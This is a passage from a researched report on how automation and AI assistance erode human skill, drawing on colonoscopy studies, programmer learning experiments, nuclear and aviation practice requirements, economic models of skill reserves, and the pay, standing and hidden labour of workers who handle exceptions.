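In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed another interpretation, *skill reallocation*. When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may focus less on spotting them and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. This becomes dangerous only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is unavailable or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question, and called for rigorous trials.

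For *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, rather than adenomas confirmed in a laboratory.

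The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Their odds of finding one were 7% lower after the AI phase than before it (95% confidence interval 24% lower to 12% higher). In Poland, the odds had fallen by about 31%. The Norwegian result is therefore evidence against a lasting loss of that size, but a smaller loss is still possible.

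The two studies addressed slightly different questions. The Polish doctors' unaided work got worse while they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also did no better with AI than without it. They may never have relied on it much, in which case their skills would have been unlikely to decline.

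Evidence from Japan makes a temporary effect less convincing as a general explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) examined a centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so colonoscopies with and without AI continued side by side, as in Poland. The study compared 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, half of them with AI, and found no decline in detection in the unaided ones. Doctors with high detection rates improved. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53. But the study covered only one centre and had no random assignment, and improvement from three years of ordinary experience could have hidden some loss of skill.

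It is therefore reasonable to accept that detection got worse at the four Polish centres, but to doubt that AI caused a lasting loss of skill there. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test both groups unaided.

### An accounting firm

Hospitals can track detection rates in colonoscopy, but many offices have no measure of how well staff would do a job without their software.

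*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm that had relied for years on software for its fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of things like buildings and machinery. When the firm stopped using the software, staff had to resume the work and found they no longer understood it well enough.

Nobody had noticed the accountants losing their skills because the software had kept producing acceptable figures. As the accountants relied on it more, they paid less attention to what it was doing, to keeping up their own knowledge, and to checking its results. Their managers became complacent too. It is also hard for an accountant who has forgotten how a calculation works to see what she is missing.

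This case study covered one firm and had no tests of the accountants' skill from before the software arrived, so it can't show how much skill they lost. A firm can also lose a skill when the people who once did the work by hand leave, even if none of them has forgotten it.

The case is a reason to be cautious about surveys of managers. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a survey in which about half of business leaders said they already observe deskilling. The other half may have no deskilling to observe, or may not have noticed it, like this firm before it gave up its software.

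### Learning with AI help

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether AI help stops programmers from learning a new skill. The 52 participants were mostly junior programmers who knew Python but not Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, and a randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

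Programmers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those who didn't averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest for debugging questions, which ask why a piece of code fails. This is worrying because human fallbacks have to find the fault when the AI's code is wrong. The programmers without AI made more errors during the task and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how to debug.

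Quiz scores in the AI group depended heavily on how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
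| Handed over the whole task | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the assistant find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The people who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI, and took no longer. But these groups were very small, and because participants chose their own approach, those curious enough to ask how the code works might have scored well anyway.

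The average effect varied across other experiments. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, by Contractor and Reyes, 211 people took a supervised test unaided, and those who had used an AI assistant beforehand scored 0.27 standard deviations higher. Most of the gain remained a week later. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations.

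The experiments agree more about who benefits. Contractor and Reyes found gains mostly among people who asked for explanations. In the larger trials, the losses were mostly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. People seem to learn with AI if they still do the thinking, although participants in these studies chose how to use it.

School pupils show a similar pattern. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and others in which pupils with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more practice problems than classmates without one, but scored lower than those classmates once the tutor was taken away.

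These experiments measure learning over a short time, whereas a doctor or engineer learns over years. Evidence from longer periods is thin but less discouraging. The seven inexperienced doctors in Pedersen and colleagues' study found a polyp in 31.9% of colonoscopies before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the first and last rates didn't differ significantly, so using AI didn't seem to make the doctors worse or measurably better at working without it. Three of the seven did no more than 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

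*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced this result.

### How quickly skill returns

There is little evidence on how quickly people recover a skill after automation. The Norwegian study comes closest, but it pooled each doctor's colonoscopies from the whole period after AI. If experienced doctors had performed worse for the first two weeks and then recovered, the average would barely have changed.

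A skill that has declined may be quicker to relearn than it was to learn the first time. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus found this with lists of syllables he had memorized, even when he could no longer recite them. An accountant who used to do fixed-asset accounting by hand should likewise relearn it faster than a new colleague could learn it. Never acquiring a skill is therefore more serious than losing it, because the worker has no earlier learning to refresh.

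Whether workers can regain a skill fast enough depends on the job. If a hospital's AI system fails for a month, doctors may return to their old standard within that time, though some patients will have received worse care in the meantime. The crew of Air France 447 had less than five minutes, and pilots in that position have to rely on the skills they already have.

### When losing a skill does not matter

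People have handed many skills over to machines without much harm. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. Calculators also rarely fail, and a pupil whose battery runs out can usually wait for a new one. Generative AI may be different because it can do the reasoning as well as the arithmetic, but this hypothesis has limited support.

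Automation can be worthwhile even if workers lose some skill. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a trial in American veterans' hospitals. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 hospitals that received AI and fell slightly at 97 others. The trial didn't test how well doctors worked without the AI, and the study's first author, Jason Dominitz, regards deskilling as an open question. He compares the technology to reversing cameras, which may make drivers dependent on them but may also prevent accidents.

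If AI raises detection by 4 percentage points when it is on, and relying on it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off, a hospital finds adenomas in more patients overall as long as it uses AI in more than 60% of colonoscopies. A hospital that uses it in 95% would raise its overall detection rate by about 3.5 points, even on the pessimistic assumption that AI caused the whole Polish decline. Patients examined during an outage would still be worse off, and a hospital could reasonably decide to protect them by having its doctors regularly practice without AI.

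It matters little if airport agents forget how to write out boarding passes by hand, because they can relearn it in minutes from a printed guide. Judging an unusual residence permit takes much longer to learn, and an agent may need to do it while the passenger's flight is boarding.

This reasoning works best when everyone can tell that the machine has stopped. If people also have to catch its silent errors, they need the skill while the machine is running. A programmer who can't debug is little help in checking AI-written code, even if the assistant is almost always available.

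## How much practice a fallback needs

A *practice floor* is the minimum amount of recent practice required of people who must be able to take over from a machine. American law sets one for nuclear reactor operators, counted in shifts, and another for airline pilots, counted in landings. Shifts and landings are easy to record, but what matters is how well someone would do the job unaided. Two economic models from 2026 try to connect practice with unaided performance, and they also help explain why a well-run organisation might deliberately let a skill fade.

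### Floors in nuclear power and aviation

An operator at an American nuclear power plant must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter to keep an active licence. This comes to 56 or 60 hours, a little over a tenth of full-time work. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift work under a licensed colleague's direction before returning, including a tour of the whole plant and the procedures for handing over between shifts. The rule is in *§ 55.53 Conditions of licenses* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), as it stood in July 2026.

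eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* defines which shifts count. The operator must hold a post that requires a licence and be responsible for its duties, so an afternoon spent watching colleagues doesn't qualify.

Ordinary shifts keep an operator familiar with a nuclear plant, but few of them include an emergency, so operators also take an operating test every year. The standard training programme lists 27 operations and faults to practise, though some don't apply to every plant. Operators practise twelve of them every year, including loss of coolant and loss of electrical power. They practise the others every two years, including a malfunction in an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. They can use a simulator for anything they don't do at the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also approve a different programme if the plant bases it on a systematic analysis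 of the job.

New reactors can come under a separate set of rules, which the NRC published in final form on 30 March 2026, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). *§ 53.780 Training, examination, and proficiency program* (eCFR) requires initial training at plants under these rules to follow the same kind of job analysis.

Gan and Gan report that airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the preceding 90 days. This rule stops a pilot from returning unprepared after a long absence, but a short-haul pilot could meet it in a day or two. It also doesn't ensure any practice flying by hand at cruising altitude, where the crew of Air France 447 had to take over from the autopilot.

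In January 2013, citing an increase in manual handling errors, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised airlines to include manual flying in ordinary flights and in training. A joint working group of government and industry made a similar recommendation that September. But in 2016 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots trained to use automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand. The FAA also had no good way to find out how often pilots flew by hand, so it could not tell whether airlines had followed its advice.

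### Skill as a stock that drains

Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, model an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. Skill in their model is like water in a leaky tank. Some drains away each period, and practice and training refill it after a delay:

next period's skill = q × current skill + u

where q is the share of skill that survives the period and u is what practice and training add. Practice is costly because people work more slowly by hand than with the machine.

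The chance of catching an error depends on the total evidence that staff have. Even unskilled staff have a little, and skill and the checker both add to it. If staff raise false alarms on 5% of sound cases, then

chance of detection = Φ(√E − 1.645)

Here E is the total evidence, and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below the number in brackets. At this rate of false alarms, each extra unit of evidence helps less than the one before.

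Suppose that unskilled staff without a checker have evidence of 0.25, a weak checker adds 2.25, and a strong one adds 16. The first unit of skill raises detection from 47% to 59% when the weak checker is running, but only from 99.1% to 99.4% when the strong one is. When either checker is down, it raises detection from 13% to 30%.

So if the checker is down a fifth of the time, the first unit of skill adds an average of nearly 13 percentage points with the weak checker, but less than 4 with the strong one. A manager who weighs the cost of practice against the errors it prevents will pay for less practice after buying the strong checker.

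Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that each minimised the combined cost of practice, training and errors. The table shows how many errors each organisation catches after the checker has worked for a long time, and how many it catches after the checker then fails.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
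| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These results come from a model, not workplace measurements. Gan and Gan chose the model's values for illustration, including a 15% loss of skill per period, and a period could be a month or a year.

The organisation with the strong checker bears all the harm from its errors and knows that skill will fade, so it isn't being careless. Over the long run it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weak checker. But when the checker is down, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. This trade-off is sensible if errors are no more common or harmful during an outage than at other times, but not if the same event, such as a botched software update, can both disable the checker and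 introduce errors.

An organisation that can pass some of the harm on to others keeps even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it.

The value of workers' skill depends on how long outages last as well as how often they happen. If outages are short and scattered, skill is worth the same to the organisation whether or not the checker is working today. In the model, the first unit of skill is then worth 2.46. If outages come in long stretches, that unit is worth 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed. The organisation then has most reason to train people after the checker fails, when it is too late for them to catch the first errors.

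A practice floor would prevent this, and in the model it adds fairly little cost. If a regulator required every organisation to stay able to catch half of all errors without its checker, those with the weak and intermediate checkers would already comply. The organisation with the strong checker would see its cost per period rise by about 15%, from 0.70 to 0.81, which is still below the 1.20 for an organisation with the intermediate checker. Unless the strong checker is much more expensive to buy, the best choice is to buy it and keep people in practice.

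Staff can also compensate for lost skill by being more suspicious. If the organisation with the strong checker tolerates false alarms on 20% of sound cases instead of 5%, it catches 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5% when the checker first fails. But someone then has to deal with four times as many false alarms, probably when people are already busy.

### The reserve needed before training helps

Training that starts when the machine fails comes too late for the first cases. Suppose that an organisation needs a skill level of 1 to meet its target and loses 10% of its skill each period. New training starts to help four periods after the failure. The organisation has to get through the first four periods with the skill it already has, which shrinks three times in that interval:

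1 → 0.90 → 0.81 → 0.729

To have a skill level of 1 in the fourth period, the organisation must start with 1/0.729, or about 1.372. In general, the reserve is the required level divided by q^(L − 1), where L is the number of periods before new training helps. Gan and Gan picked these numbers to make the arithmetic clear, and the result is sensitive to them. If training took eight periods to help, the reserve would be 2.09. If it took four but the organisation lost 20% of its skill each period, the reserve would be 1.95.

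The same arithmetic applies to staff who leave, so a steady flow of trainees can replace a large reserve. Suppose an airport needs ten agents who can judge unusual residence permits, one leaves each month, and a replacement takes four months to train. If the airport starts recruiting only when its software fails, it needs 14 agents at that point, because four will leave during the four months of training. If one trainee already qualifies each month, ten agents are enough, because each newcomer replaces the agent who leaves.

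People probably get better at the job as they do it by hand during the outage. The calculation ignores this, so it probably overstates the reserve needed. The reserve can be zero if the organisation can safely wait, suspend the service or use a second checker that still works. For example, a bank can hold a doubtful payment until the morning, although waiting isn't possible for pilots during a flight.

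### Practice as an investment in workers

In June 2026, Singh and colleagues published a model of how much a firm should involve a worker in a job that AI does better. This involvement, which they call *engagement*, lowers output now because the worker is less productive than the AI, but it builds skill that the firm will need if the AI later fails and she has to do the job alone. The firm can invest in her skill in the model's first period and may need that skill in the second.

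AI can improve in two ways in this model. *Capability* is how good its output is when it works, and *reliability* is how often it works. Workers learn partly by taking over when the AI fails, so a more reliable AI gives them less practice. To keep a worker's skill steady, the firm needs to set

engagement = γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the chance that the AI fails, φ is how fast workers learn and γ is how fast they forget. With the rates from one of the paper's examples (φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3), she needs an engagement level of 57% if the AI fails 45% of the time, and 92% if it fails 5% of the time.

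As the AI becomes more reliable, it takes more engagement to maintain a worker's skill, but the firm has less reason to pay for that engagement because it will need her less often. If workers can't leave, the AI's future capability doesn't affect the firm's decision, because a worker's skill matters to the firm only when the AI isn't working.

A firm whose workers can't leave engages the least skilled most. It chooses a skill level good enough for a fallback and tries to bring everyone up to it. It stops there because wages rise with skill at an increasing rate, and it would pay for the extra skill all the time but use it only when the AI failed. In the same example, the AI completes half of a standard workload correctly when it works, and the firm wants workers who could complete about 25% of the workload unaided. It fully engages those who start below about 22% and leaves out those above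 about 29%, whose skill will still be adequate after it has faded.

This pattern can reverse if workers can move to a rival. Singh and colleagues assume that all firms pay the same market wage for a given skill level, so a firm attracts people by offering jobs that build skill. Extra skill is worth more to workers who are already highly skilled, because wages rise fastest at the top of the skill range. Engaging these workers also sacrifices less output, since they are almost as productive as the AI. The firm may therefore concentrate engagement on the most skilled workers who are still below the AI's level. A more capable AI now increases engagement, because workers have more to learn from it, while a more reliable AI can increase or reduce engagement.

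Worker mobility can also discourage firms from investing in skills at all, because a worker who leaves takes her skill with her. In one example with two identical firms, one engages its workers fully and the other not at all. The second earns about 4% more per worker because it later hires people the first has trained. This is a good argument for industry-wide minimum practice requirements. If every airline must keep its pilots in practice, none can save money by neglecting its own pilots and hiring a rival's.

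### How far to trust the models

Neither paper tests its model on workplace data, and the two models make conflicting assumptions about what people contribute while the automated system is working. Gan and Gan assume that skilled people catch extra errors while the checker is working, so a better checker can replace them. Singh and colleagues assume that while the AI is working, involving a worker only reduces output. The first assumption seems right for a radiologist who reads a scan alongside an AI system, and the second for a clerk who would be redoing work the AI does better.

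A third possibility is that skilled people make better use of the machine. An expert may know which of the checker's warnings to take seriously, for example. A better checker could then make skill more valuable, and the prediction that organisations will let skill fade could be wrong. Gan and Gan suggest testing staff with and without the checker to see whether it improves the performance of skilled staff more than that of less skilled staff.

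Their model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed. If it fails silently, nobody starts retraining, and people who trust the checker may look less carefully than they would without one. Detection could then be worse than the 21.5% in the table. The model further assumes that people and the checker make different mistakes. If both rely on the same out-of-date reference material, the human reviewer adds less than the model implies.

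How fast skill fades is also uncertain. The colonoscopy studies conflict on whether doctors lose any lasting skill, so a loss of 15% per period may be far too high for some jobs.

In the model by Singh and colleagues, the least skilled workers lose the most skill when AI takes over their work, and workers who are better than the AI lose none. The Polish colonoscopy results tentatively suggest the opposite, since the doctors with the highest initial detection rates declined most. Experts also seem unlikely to keep any demanding skill without practising it.

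The AI in Singh and colleagues' examples is very unreliable. It fails 35% to 45% of the time in the example above, and in another, engagement peaks when the AI fails about half the time. That peak depends on the assumption that people learn best from a mixture of working and failing AI. When Singh and colleagues tried versions in which people learn only from working AI or only from failing AI, the peak weakened or disappeared. These results don't justify choosing a less reliable system to train staff.

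The reserve arithmetic is more dependable than either theory of how firms behave because it needs only a target, a rate of loss and a training time, which an organisation can estimate for its own staff.

### Ways to supply practice

The easiest way to keep people in practice is to give them work that has to be done anyway. Suppose an agent needs to judge 20 unusual permits a month to stay sharp. If the desk receives 200 a month, that is enough for ten agents. If better software cuts the number to 60, that is enough for only three, and the airline must create practice for the others or accept a smaller reserve. Managers would also have to share the permits out deliberately, because they will tend to give every hard case to the best agent.

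Planned manual work adds practice on real cases, with all their variety. The FAA recommended this to airlines. Singh and colleagues mention versions from other fields, such as keeping some settings free of AI or making newcomers handle a minimum number of cases before they can use it. The oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before using AI.

Switching off automation so that workers can practice reduces output, and sometimes this harms the public. If AI raises a hospital's adenoma detection rate by 4 percentage points, switching it off for a tenth of colonoscopies lowers the overall rate by 0.4 points, so doctors would miss adenomas in four more patients out of every thousand.

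Manual work alone may not be enough either. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after they started using it, a far larger share than most employers would set aside for practice, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, the doctors may have needed feedback more than extra practice, since a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out.

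Simulators can provide that feedback, and they let people practise handling dangerous faults without putting anyone at risk. They also have the best evidence of the methods considered here. A 2011 review by McGaghie and colleagues, cited by Gan and Gan, found that simulation with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for teaching specific medical skills, but maintaining a skill may be different. A 2020 review by Vlasblom and colleagues found that skill retention in safety-critical jobs depends on initial training, practice or refreshers, and task complexity.

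A simulator's main weakness is that it contains only the situations somebody has thought of. It also has to resemble the real system closely enough for the practice to carry over. American rules require reactor simulators to do so, down to the arrangement of the controls. A nuclear plant can justify the expense of such a simulator, but for a check-in desk, a training copy of the software and a file of old cases would probably be enough.

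Drills with the system switched off test things that a simulator usually leaves out. An airport that turned off its kiosks for an hour would learn whether the printed passenger lists exist, who has the authority to start manual mode and how many agents can do the work. A drill on a quiet afternoon would teach it little about coping with a crowd, though. Some systems are too dangerous to switch off. When a nuclear plant rehearses an emergency at its real control panel, the rules let operators talk through their actions instead of using the controls.

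Rotation moves people between automated work and work they still do by hand, such as the exceptions desk. It needs little equipment and protects the organisation when one expert leaves. But it spreads the same amount of practice over more people, so each gets less. It also works only while some manual work remains. The 40 supervised hours for reactor operators are a useful model for people returning after a long gap.

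Gan and Gan cite no trials of manual shifts, switch-off drills or rotation, and neither paper shows what these methods cost in a real workplace. It therefore makes sense to combine methods to suit the job, using simulators for rare emergencies and manual work for everyday judgement, and to measure the results.

Gan and Gan recommend borrowing from the reactor rules. An organisation would set a minimum amount of unaided checking, test people regularly without the machine, and supervise the return of anyone who falls short. The reactor rules set their minimum in hours, but this one would be based on how many errors people need to catch.

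Such tests have to be quite large. With 100 cases that contain errors and 100 that don't, an organisation could distinguish staff who catch half of the errors from staff who catch 90%, but it could not detect the skill they lose in a single period of the model. To detect that loss, it would need to test more cases, combine the results of many people or wait longer between tests.

An employer could also consider the loss of skill before it automates a job. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a scoring system from the Spanish bank Santander's AI lab that counts lost expertise and the lack of a manual fallback against automation. The lab set the weights by consensus, and the examples are stylised. The system also gives a warning when machines do at least 80% of a process, measured by time, unless regulations require a human at any step. That exception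 seems unwise, because the required person may be out of practice too.

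## Pay, standing and blame for the workers who handle exceptions

Practice costs money, and employers are more likely to pay for it if they regard handling exceptions as skilled work. Bainbridge doubted that it would stay skilled. She thought monitoring was one of the worst kinds of job for an operator who could no longer take over, because it was boring and very responsible but gave no chance to build the skill it required. She also noticed that operators reduced to monitoring sometimes insisted on high pay as the last symbol of a status that the work no longer justified.

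Other workers, such as agents whose easy cases now go to a machine, have the opposite problem. Their jobs are more demanding, perhaps at the same pay. Whether automation makes a job more or less demanding seems to depend on which tasks the machine takes.

### Which tasks the machine takes

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two American clerical jobs. In 1980, accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks checked stock, kept records and computed prices. Software then took over much of the routine work in both jobs. By 2018, accounting clerks' typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, had risen from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number had fallen from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks' pay had fallen from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number had risen from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

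Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks left for people. Accounting clerks kept the problem-solving, which takes training, while inventory clerks mostly kept counting, stocking and weighing, which almost anyone can do.

The model assumes that someone who can do a hard task can also do an easier one, but not the reverse. It also assumes that everyone who holds a job must be able to do every task in it that the machine doesn't. If a machine takes over the simple tasks, workers spend more of their time on the hard ones, fewer people qualify, and pay rises. If it takes over the hard tasks, more people qualify, so employment grows and pay falls.

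Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 occupations. To measure expertise independently of pay, they used the rarity of the words in official descriptions of each job's tasks. The word "conduit", for example, suggests specialised knowledge because most people rarely see it. They then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new.

Removing tasks changes a job's average expertise by

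s × (A − R)

where s is the share of tasks removed, A is the job's original average expertise and R is the average expertise of the removed tasks. File clerks lost 13% of their tasks, including punching data onto cards. Those tasks scored −1.55 on average, compared with 0.22 for the whole job, where one unit is a standard deviation across occupations. Losing them raised the average by 0.13 × 1.77, or 0.23. But the clerks also gained tasks, such as typing file numbers into a computer, which scored even lower and reduced the average by 0.28. A machine can therefore take the simple work out of a job and still leave it slightly less expert, if looking after the machine is simple work too.

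Across all the occupations, a rise of one standard deviation in expertise was associated with an 18% rise in wages. Employment tended to fall in jobs that came to require more expertise and to grow in those that came to require less. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with both wages and employment rising in jobs that gained tasks.

These averages don't predict the future of a single job very well. Changes in expertise explain only about 4% of the differences in wage growth that remain after allowing for the number of tasks and the broad type of occupation. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because better software let fewer clerks do all the accounting that employers wanted. Official job descriptions are also unlikely to mention calming angry customers.

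The direction can also change over time. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of Amazon's warehouses. Inventory software first took over the tracking and calculating, and left people with physical work that needed little training. Robots may now take over much of that work, and the remaining jobs could be fewer, more technical and better paid, though this second stage is still mostly a forecast.

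### Check-in agents, checkout attendants and remote assistants

For check-in agents, the theory makes no clear prediction. Software took over both simple tasks, such as printing boarding passes, and expert ones, such as remembering the entry rules of dozens of countries. Agents kept the hard task of judging exemptions and the easy one of showing passengers how to use a kiosk. The high turnover that IATA reports among staff who check documents suggests that employers pay little extra for the hard task, but turnover also depends on shift patterns, contracts and the local job market.

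The theory's prediction is clearer for self-checkout attendants. Cashiers already scored about 1.3 standard deviations below the average on the expertise measure. The machine handles scanning and payment, while the attendant checks ages, clears faults and watches for theft. Most adults could learn these tasks quickly, so the theory gives little reason to expect a raise, even if the attendant now deals with six customers instead of one.

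Responsibility alone doesn't bring high pay either. According to lecture slides from MIT (2026), the median American crossing guard earns $36,370 a year and the median air traffic controller earns $137,380. Both workers prevent collisions, and a mistake by either can kill someone. But few people can do the controller's job, and it takes years of training.

Remote assistants for driverless cars answer short questions rather than drive, which is a taxi driver's main task. Companies can also recruit them in other countries, as Waymo does in the Philippines. Both facts increase the number of people who could do the work, which should hold down pay. But workers who deal with police and collisions, or who drive stuck cars remotely, need rarer skills, so the same fleet can create both well-paid and badly paid exception jobs.

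Applying the theory to fallbacks assumes that the tasks the machine leaves to people stay together in one job, but an employer can split them. If an airline sends every doubtful residence permit to a small team of experts, those experts have a better job than the old check-in agent, and the agents still at the desk have a worse one. The split may be efficient, but the desk agents lose the practice that could have made them experts.

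It is too early to say which pattern AI will produce. In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues wrote that the expected shift of human work towards checking and oversight was visible in experiments but barely so in labour-market data.

### What the work is like

Pay statistics also miss much of what exception workers do. For *AI in Context* (2019), Alexandra Mateescu and Madeleine Elish of the research institute Data & Society studied new technology on farms and in grocery shops. They found that self-checkout changed cashiers' work more than it replaced cashiers' work. Staff showed customers how to use the machines, dealt with errors, and put up with their frustration when something went wrong. Mateescu and Elish argue that the technology worked only because of this labour, which shops tended not to count as part of the system.

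Skilled workers do similar repairs. *Repairing Innovation* (2020), by Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, describes how Duke University Hospital introduced an AI system that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Nurses monitored the warnings and phoned the doctors in the emergency department. A warning from a nurse on another ward could sound like criticism, so the nurses learned to study a patient's notes first and choose a good time to call. This work was not part of the software, but the warnings would have been useless if irritated doctors had ignored them.

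Both studies relied on interviews and observation at a few sites. They show clearly what the extra work involves, but not how common it is or how much time it takes.

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild coined the term *emotional labour* for managing one's own feelings to produce the right feelings in customers, and developed it in *The Managed Heart* (1983), which drew on interviews with flight attendants. Exception handling requires a lot of it. Customers whose check-in or payment goes smoothly don't need to speak to anyone, so staff mainly meet those who have had a problem. If a camera at a self-checkout flags an item that a customer failed to scan, the attendant has to approach someone who may be a thief, or may be an honest customer who will feel insulted.

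The pace of the work depends on how many machines one person has to mind. In 2025, Long Beach, California, began requiring large food and drug stores to provide at least one employee for every three self-checkout machines. Some supermarkets closed their self-checkouts instead, which suggests that the machines had been saving money partly because so few employees attended them.

Other exception workers never meet the customer. In *Ghost Work* (2019), the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri studied people in the United States and India who do short tasks for online platforms. In one example, an Uber driver has shaved off his beard. The app asks him for a selfie, and software can't match it to the photograph on file. The system sends both pictures to a worker in India, who has moments to decide whether they show the same man. Neither the driver nor his passenger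 knows that she exists, but he may lose access to the app if she makes a mistake or takes too long.

This is an ordinary declared exception, but the handoff goes to someone with no colleague to ask and no information beyond two photographs. Gray and Suri found that platform workers also spent unpaid time looking for tasks and could lose their accounts without explanation. Hara and colleagues (2018) studied 2,676 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and estimated that their median earnings were about $2 an hour, counting unpaid time. Only 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Those workers did all kinds of small tasks, so the figures aren't specific to exceptions.

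Some of the remaining cases are also distressing. Content moderators review posts that automatic filters can't classify with confidence, including images of violence and abuse. In 2025, the labour-rights group Equidem published interviews with moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya, many of whom described harm to their mental health. Equidem is a campaigning organisation and its interviewees may not be typical, but distressing material is hard to avoid in a job that consists of reviewing such posts.

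### Credit for the machine

When workers are hidden, a company can easily present their work as the machine's. Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets shoppers take goods from the shelves and leave, while cameras and sensors work out the bill. The technology news site The Information reported that about 1,000 people in India helped run it. In 2022 they reportedly had to review about 700 of every 1,000 sales, compared with Amazon's internal target of 50.

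Amazon called this inaccurate. It said that the reviewers mainly labelled video to improve the software, and that they checked purchases only in the small minority of visits when the system wasn't confident. Only the purchase checks would make them human fallbacks. If people really reviewed 70% of sales, they were doing much of the checkout work themselves, but Amazon hasn't published data that would resolve the dispute.

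Nate was a start-up whose app was supposed to use AI to complete online purchases. In April 2025, American prosecutors charged its founder with defrauding investors. They alleged that the app's true automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in a Philippine call centre were completing the purchases by hand.

Companies that overstate what their software does can mislead managers as well as investors. A manager who believes software handles nearly every case will plan for too few people. The workers also have a weaker case for better pay if their employer's product depends on the claim that nobody is doing their job.

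### Permission to override

An exception worker's standing depends on what she is allowed to decide as well as what she earns. In a 2002 study of student finance and traffic fines in the Netherlands, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how the officials who met the public remained, but discretion over the important choices had passed from them to the people who designed the computer systems.

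A worker may have a formal right to override an automated system and still have good reasons not to use it. Suppose an airline agent is 80% sure that an app has wrongly rejected a passenger's visa, and wrongly refusing a passenger would cost the airline about as much as wrongly accepting one. The airline should want the agent to override. But suppose she has to justify each override in writing, and her manager sees the overrides that turn out badly but never hears about the refusals she should have reversed. Overriding can then only hurt her, so she would do better to let the refusal stand even if she were 99% sure it was wrong.

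From 2014, a computer at Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change a person's profile, but a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil-rights group, found that they did so in fewer than 1% of cases. The reasons clerks gave included lack of time and fear of repercussions from their supervisors, although the rate could also be low because the computer was usually right.

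The penalty can also be a performance target. In 2023, the health news site STAT reported that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth said the tool was a guide and did not determine coverage. Even so, an employee with such a target can't depart from the prediction often, however good her reasons.

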